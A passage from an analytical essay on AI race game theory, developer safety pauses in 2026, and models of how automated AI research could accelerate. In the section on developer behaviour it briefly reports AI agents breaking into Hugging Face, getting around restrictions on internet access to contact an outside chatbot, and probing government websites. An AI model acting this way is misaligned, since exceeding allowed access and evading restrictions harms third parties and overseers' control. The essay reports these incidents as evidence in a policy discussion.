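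They set out a reasonable reply before arguing against it. Researchers may learn more about safety from powerful systems than from weak ones, and powerful systems may do some of the safety research themselves. If so, a developer that moves slowly also makes slower progress on safety. This is a good reason not to stop permanently at today's level, but it doesn't justify skipping precautions at each later level. Many of the remedies are also political, and a better AI system can't quickly write and pass a law.

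Carelessness can also slow a developer down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that hasty development might cause small accidents, which turn the public against AI and stall progress. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that expects such interruptions has a selfish reason to be careful, which the 2013 model leaves out.

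Another assumption is that there is one prize and one winner. The formula represents the size of the prize as enmity, because a team that would be comfortable in second place has little to fear from a rival's success. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 leads the leader to take full precautions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon allow that the runner-up might even do better than the winner by benefiting from the winner's work. If the AI market supports several profitable companies, the model gives much less reason to worry.

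The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, including the team that causes it. If so, even a selfish team should want to avoid one. But the people making decisions may value winning far more than the rest of us do. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a lot. Politicians could go further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". That attitude corresponds to an enmity above 1, which the model excludes.

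The risk of a shared disaster also gives each side a reason to make its rival safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and his co-authors want countries to share methods of aligning AI for the same reason. The 2013 model doesn't include this option. If a leader could give its follower a way to make a system safe that took little effort, both could take more care without slowing down.

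### Using a lead to buy safety

The formula *d*/*e* implies that the world is safer when the leader is far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about countries in Situational Awareness in 2024. He expects developers will need to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move a large share of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be well ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably keep going as fast as it could, because a six-month delay would leave it four months behind.

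He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build up a large lead and "cash in" part of it for safety. Once it is clear that they will win, they would offer to share the benefits with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts safety rules. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful because, if a few months' advantage could be decisive, either side could gain everything by secretly breaking the agreement, and both would know this.

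Anyone who wants a single country or company to slow down has to answer this argument. Its weak point is the assumption that the leader will use its lead to improve safety. The leader in the 2013 model does so automatically because it has nothing else to gain from the lead. Real leaders may prefer to use theirs for profit or power. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced its intention to dominate AI but shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled away, and they warn that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

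If the United States speeds up to gain a two-year lead and China speeds up in response, the United States may end up with the same two-month lead, less time for safety, and more enmity. Aschenbrenner argues that China will compete as hard as it can anyway once it understands what AI can do. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that prediction is right.

The argument also creates a difficulty for the scenario, whose first claim is that competition makes a developer careless and whose third is that the developer's lead grows. A growing lead should relieve the competitive pressure. Both claims can be true only if the leader cuts safety while its rival is still close, wants to stay far ahead for other reasons, or needs more time for safety than its lead provides. AI 2027 relies mostly on the last explanation. In that scenario, OpenBrain is only two or three months ahead, so a long pause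 would use up its whole lead, however wide the gap in capability.

### Whether the race is a trap

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. If this is right, appeals for restraint will fail unless some outside power enforces it.

Abraham and colleagues examine when the description fits. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance *x*, less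 than one half, of building AGI first.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. On average it gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to be the first to accelerate but each will do so if it expects the other to.

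Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. If acceleration by either country harms each of them by 10, both accelerate, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had. If the harm is 30, mutual caution is stable, provided that each country trusts the other to stay cautious.

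In both games, a country that sees its rival accelerate should follow. This depends on the assumption that a second reckless project adds no danger, because the first already imposes the shared loss on both countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon list this assumption among those that a better model might change. With the numbers above, if the second project added more than 20 to the loss, a country would do better to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

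In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the cautious pace brings good returns in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works only if the country making it can detect cheating, and it works less well as AGI approaches, because there are fewer future rounds to lose.

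The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, has a simpler model that includes the chance that the winner loses control of its system. If neither side builds, both get 0. Call the value of winning *W*, and suppose that losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good. A side that builds alone with a probability *q* of losing control can expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qkW*

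This is negative once *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). Above that point each side prefers to pause if the other does, so an agreement to pause is stable. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their estimates a mutual pause could well be stable.

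How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, even though fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. It does affect how much each side needs to trust the other. With a 20% chance of losing control and *k* = 9, if losing the race is exactly as bad as winning is good, a side does better to pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to about 71%. People who fear a Chinese victory therefore have a good reason to demand strict verification, but their fear doesn't show that a pause is impossible.

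A commenter on the post objected that winning might give an individual leader a vastly longer life, which would make it worth a great deal of risk. That would lower *k* and raise the threshold. Nobody can measure *k*, so a model like this can't settle the matter, but it can show that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma are assuming either that the risk is low or that the prize is worth it.

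Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with illustrative payoffs. They begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries are cautious, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone is cautious. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, then the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. That result is fragile, since a payoff of 3.1 for racing alone would bring the dilemma back, but their case would be stronger if they also lowered that payoff to reflect the danger. With their final payoffs, a country whose rival races still does better to race, so they argue for influencing the rival's choice through agreements, verification and perhaps deterrence.

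Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

Grace has long argued that the comparison with an arms race is misleading, because one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than someone else would. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes rival cities that each hurry to drag a large wooden horse through their own gates. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and other cities pulling theirs in is no reason for a city to do the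 same.

She argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. That undermines the excuse that a company had no choice, and the assumption that rivals will never agree to stop. It does much less to undermine the scenario, which requires only that developers cut safety, whether or not they are right to. If anything, a race based on a mistake is more frightening than one based on good reasons, though a mistake is also easier to correct, because a developer who realises that the system may be dangerous can decide not to build it.

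### Whether China is racing

People in Washington who argue for developing AI quickly usually mention China. Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States, including technology companies with an interest in telling it. The United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

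In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued for similar reasons that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download. This evidence reveals little about secret programmes, and governments can change course. Rendall and his co-authors concede that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

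If they are right about China, an American slowdown would do less harm than its opponents claim. But this doesn't refute the scenario's first claim, because American companies still compete with each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Fear of a rival can have the same effect as competition, even if the rival isn't racing. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will behave like one of the teams in the 2013 model.

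### What developers did in 2026

The clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its systems become more capable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that version 3.0 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the model follows nearly the same rule, taking as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic has presented itself as unusually cautious, so a less cautious company would probably not promise more.

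The American government has mostly pushed in the same direction. In September, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Yet two developers did pause some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluators' tests of its systems' hacking skills.

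In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Within days there were reports that it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

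These pauses are evidence against the strong claim that no company will stop while its rivals carry on. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable systems with several strong competitors close behind. The pauses are weaker evidence against the claim that companies take less care than they would without rivals. In the 2013 model, even a leader under heavy competitive pressure takes some precautions, and a few weeks is about as long as a company with a short lead could pause without losing it. The pauses also followed embarrassing failures, so the companies may have been protecting their reputations or trying to head off regulation. Stronger evidence would be a company stopping for six months because of an ambiguous warning that the public didn't know about, which is roughly what OpenBrain's safety team asks for in AI 2027.

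On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between those companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Staff at AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what anyone else did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and that Musk agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

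Altman's promise to match Anthropic fits a coordination game, where each side is willing to be careful if the other is. But letting evaluators in probably delays a company only a little. Slowing down would set it back much more, and Amodei asked for coordination on that instead of going first. His choice is consistent with Anthropic's new policy and with the model's prediction that a company without a large lead won't stop alone.

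On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks bad publicity but no legal penalty. It could still help if the auditors' findings let companies see that their rivals were being careful, since in a coordination game that assurance may be enough to make them careful too.

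Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could reduce the risk of a misunderstanding after an accident. A joint slowdown would be a much larger step, because each government would need a way to check how fast the other's companies were training new systems.

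## How automated AI research could speed itself up

A pause of a few weeks sets a developer back fairly little at today's pace of progress. It would set the developer back far more if automated research sped progress up, as the scenario's second claim implies.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then builds better systems. Software improvements alone (better training methods, data and code) could drive this loop on the chips a company already owns.

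The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but automation could give one of them millions. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

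The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though they expect the cost of running these systems to fall quickly.

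A single increase in the size of the workforce would speed up research, but the effect would fade as good ideas became harder to find. Automated research could sustain the speedup because its workforce would keep growing. When people used tools to make better tools in the past, they still did most of the work themselves. After full automation, every gain in software efficiency would enlarge the whole workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

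### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare the software loop with two others, one that runs through chip design and one through chip production. They call their numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Room for improvement before physical limits |
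|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them | Months to adapt the factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, and building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

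The software loop is the fastest because it requires no manufacturing. A developer can use a better training method in its next training run and can fine-tune an existing model in much less than three months. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference when a company already owns a vast number of old ones. Nvidia's sales of AI chips have doubled about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate it would take about a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

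AI companies will probably automate software research first, because they can record their own staff's work and use it as training data. Chip researchers work at other companies, often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and need physical experiments to find out whether an idea works. Automating chip production would also require very capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles their output, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster still. Software progress is less certain to accelerate, because twice as many researchers may not find twice as many good ideas. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider it fairly plausible that a software explosion would stall after about a thousandfold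 improvement, followed by slower growth driven by hardware. This slower growth would give everyone else years to react. The scenario depends mainly on the software loop, which a single company could run in its own data centres.

### When each doubling comes sooner

The software loop accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which all progress consists of writing papers. At first the company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

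Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The first takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce is growing.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

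Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. The same contest appears in an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress in general:

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, meaning how much research each chip can do. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *k* is a constant.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers repeat each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

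The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

Once AI does all the research, labour depends on efficiency. If *C* is the amount of computing power used to run AI researchers, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives

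rate of change of *A* = *k* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

With the stock of chips fixed, *C* doesn't change, so only *A* can speed up progress. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that *A*'s percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, and lowers it if β is larger.

Most of the literature expresses this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

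*r* = λ/β

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. When λ is 1, *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.6 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as many.

In what follows, *r* always means λ/β. Ord uses the same letter for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is about 1.33.

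An *r* of exactly 1 would give steady exponential growth. This seems unlikely to happen by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential by tightening the rules when progress became alarmingly fast and relaxing them when it seemed slow. Many countries managed COVID in a similar way.

### How long a tenfold speed-up takes

The equation also shows how quickly progress would accelerate. If *g* is the growth rate at the start, then after *t* years the pace of progress has multiplied by

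1 / (1 − (λ − β)*gt*)

It reaches ten times its starting value when the denominator falls to 0.1, which happens after

0.9 / ((λ − β)*g*) years

Suppose that λ is 1, *r* is 1.5, and efficiency is growing sixfold a year at the start. Then β is two thirds, so λ − β is one third. Sixfold growth corresponds to a *g* of 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. The tenfold speed-up takes 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.79), or about 1.5 years. Other values give quite different results:

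| *r* (with λ = 1) | Growth in efficiency at the start | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Sixfold a year | Rises tenfold in about 1.5 years |
| 1.5 | Threefold a year | Rises tenfold in about 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | Sixfold a year | Rises tenfold in about 3 years |
| 0.8 | Sixfold a year | Falls to about 60% in 1.5 years |

Sixfold growth is close to the rate that Chan and colleagues use, and threefold growth is the older figure in Davidson and colleagues' calculations.

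If *r* is lower, efficiency also has to improve more to produce the same speed-up. A tenfold rise in pace requires a thousandfold improvement in efficiency if *r* is 1.5, but a millionfold improvement if it is 1.2. If software can improve a trillionfold at most, a millionfold improvement would use up half of the possible doublings, and *r* would probably have started to fall by then. An *r* only slightly above 1 might therefore never produce a tenfold speed-up.

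The value of *r* determines whether progress will accelerate, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and *r* is still 1.5, the difference between λ and β is half as large, and the tenfold speed-up takes three years instead of one and a half.

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues average the estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace has risen more than tenfold, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula above gives 15 months with the same values, mainly because it lets progress accelerate during the first doubling too.

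The supplement's λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if researchers made each other much more productive and never got in each other's way. Ord restricts λ to 1 or less, as economists usually do. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the formula gives 21 months instead of 15. The difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about *r*, but it makes the supplement's estimate somewhat too short.

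All these calculations start from roughly today's pace, but millions of automated researchers would already have sped up research. Eth and Davidson speculate that efficiency and capability together might be doubling every month by then. If so, with an *r* of 1.5 and a λ of 1, the pace would rise tenfold in another four months.

The same head start makes a fizzle less reassuring, because software could still improve a great deal before progress faded. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together, but it would begin with systems that can already do all of AI research.

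### Why the curve need not reach infinity

Taken literally, the equation implies that with an *r* of 1.5 and sixfold growth, the pace rises tenfold after 18 months and efficiency becomes infinite after 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. He also argues that infinite growth is much harder to get than the equation suggests, even ignoring physical limits.

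One reason is that the standard equation allows too few kinds of growth. Under it, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. But suppose AI researchers become slightly more productive as they become more numerous, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Then *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. It might go from 100 to 10,000, then to 100 million, then to 10 quadrillion, at equal intervals. This growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* remains finite at every date.

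Ord admits that this formula describes a narrow case. More importantly, he points out that each improvement takes time to feed back into research, because somebody has to train the new model, test it and put it to work first. He calls this delay the generation time. If it never falls below three months, improvements can compound at most four times a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can become enormous but not infinite.

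To reach infinity by a given date, the loop would have to run infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never add up to more than two years, however many there are. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years. Ord proves that with the first kind of shrinking, the loop can reach infinity by a given date even if the improvement in each round never gets larger. With the second kind, it can't do so however large the improvements are.

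The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. If computers design faster computers, each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole series finishes within four years.

Eth and Davidson apply the same reasoning to training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into eight months. But shortening the runs uses up some of the gains in training efficiency. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, the developer could finish each run in a third of the time and have only a tenfold gain left for building a better system.

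Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools. But that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and if the model stays the same, the gains will soon run out. Davidson and colleagues guess that AI progress could conceivably become 100 times faster than in recent years, because developers can make and test some improvements within a day. They also expect such improvements to run out eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress.

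The delay slows the acceleration long before anything approaches infinity. In the earlier case, with an *r* of 1.5 and sixfold growth, if improvements reach the AI researchers only once every three months, the average pace over a quarter takes about three years to rise tenfold instead of one and a half. This fits Davidson's estimate, reported by Eth and Davidson, that having to train new models would make the transition to strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long. Such a delay would be very useful to a safety team, but it wouldn't prevent the acceleration.

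*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit using an equation with a built-in delay. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback from better AI by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. The ratio equals *r* in the growth equation above. Each development cycle can multiply the effect of a small improvement by at most this ratio, however many researchers a company has. With a ratio of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 50% a quarter.

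Burtsev also shows that progress can be very fast without feeding on itself. In his basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more people moves faster, but the ratio stays the same. Progress can also start feeding on itself before anyone notices an acceleration. Ord adds that without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will explode. He suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times.

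A company's discoveries can also help its rivals make discoveries that the company then uses. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, which is too low to sustain acceleration. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the ratio for the pair is 1.1, and their progress accelerates. An industry could therefore have an intelligence explosion even if no company in it could have one alone.

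In a scenario Ord considers quite plausible, progress accelerates while automation shortens the loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady exponential, much faster than the human one, and finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits. The standard equation could describe the first stage well and still be completely wrong about the later ones.

### Efficiency and intelligence

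The equation's name overstates its connection to intelligence. If *A* is the amount of research each chip can do, doubling *A* gives a company twice as many copies of the same researcher without making any of them more intelligent. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

That is reasonable once AI can do every part of the research, an assumption built into the equation. Before then, extra copies may be worth much less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share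 of research tasks that AI can do at all.

In Tadepalli's model, research needs many different tasks, and a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI can do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, but those tasks still limit research output. With the value he uses for how well tasks can replace each other, even unlimited AI labour would multiply output by only about six. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 370 times. Making AI more capable without making it more efficient isn't enough either, because the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

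A software explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates that capability probably does, while efficiency is close to the borderline, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The true chance may well be lower, because his model considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training.

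Chan and colleagues also consider a version in which *A* measures training efficiency, so that a given stock of chips produces more capable systems instead of more copies. They keep the equation the same by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to *A*, an assumption they admit is questionable. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, progress could be faster than the equation implies.

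A better model would need a scale for intelligence, but there is no agreed one, and whether AI progress counts as accelerating can depend on which scale is used. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

METR's time horizon, which becomes infinite in some of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, has a related problem. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before breaking down, which would be infinite for a machine that never broke down. Similarly, a system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

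The scenario doesn't require infinite growth, or even continuing acceleration. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. At that speed, a safety team that would have had two years to study a system before its successor arrived would have about ten weeks.

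## How fast the transition could be

The growth equations allow a tenfold speed-up within a year or two of full automation. But they leave out most of what could slow research down, and the evidence on those obstacles is limited. It comes largely from counts of published papers, estimates of what AI companies pay their staff, and the companies' descriptions of their own work.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

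Progress accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each area, and compared growth in that number with estimates of how quickly the software had improved.

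Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues report wide 90% intervals. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, but the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, start below it.

Earlier estimates are no more decisive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. The standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 is quite possible. In four other areas of software, the median was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

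Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, so some of the effort behind them is counted under another field. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each area, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Chan and colleagues add that companies were rapidly buying chips throughout the period. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case the estimate of *r* is too high.

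Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two thirds of the input, total input grew slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* is just under 1. This method has the opposite fault, because it ignores academic research that OpenAI used. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*. Two reasonable methods give about 1.9 and just under 1 for the same technology, and the threshold lies between them.

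In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predicting an intelligence explosion requires far better evidence than its proponents have offered. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer hardware doubled in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry kept spending more money and adding more people as the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold.

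The chip example actually suits the other side. Capacity doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore bought about five doublings of capacity, which means an *r* of about 5. Ideas became much harder to find and the returns were still far above the threshold. (The effort includes equipment as well as researchers, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower.)

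Thorstad's doubts about how long rapid growth can last are better founded. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also objects to treating better hardware as greater intelligence. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an outline of his paper, Bostrom inferred from past progress in hardware and software that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that 50 years of hardware progress have brought diminishing gains in intelligence.

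These points count heavily against Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite two or three days later. They count much less against a tenfold speed-up that lasts a year or two and then fades, which would be enough for the scenario. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes in its simulations that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. Nobody has measured where those limits are.

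### Whether experiments need ever more chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but the same data centres, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well thinking can replace experiments by looking at how companies responded when computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1% fall in this relative price leads a company to use 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on *r*. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually stops the acceleration, unless each discovery makes the next one so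 much easier that even a fixed human workforce would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception fairly implausible.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 company-years in total between 2014 and 2024. Over that period the price of computing power fell steeply and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

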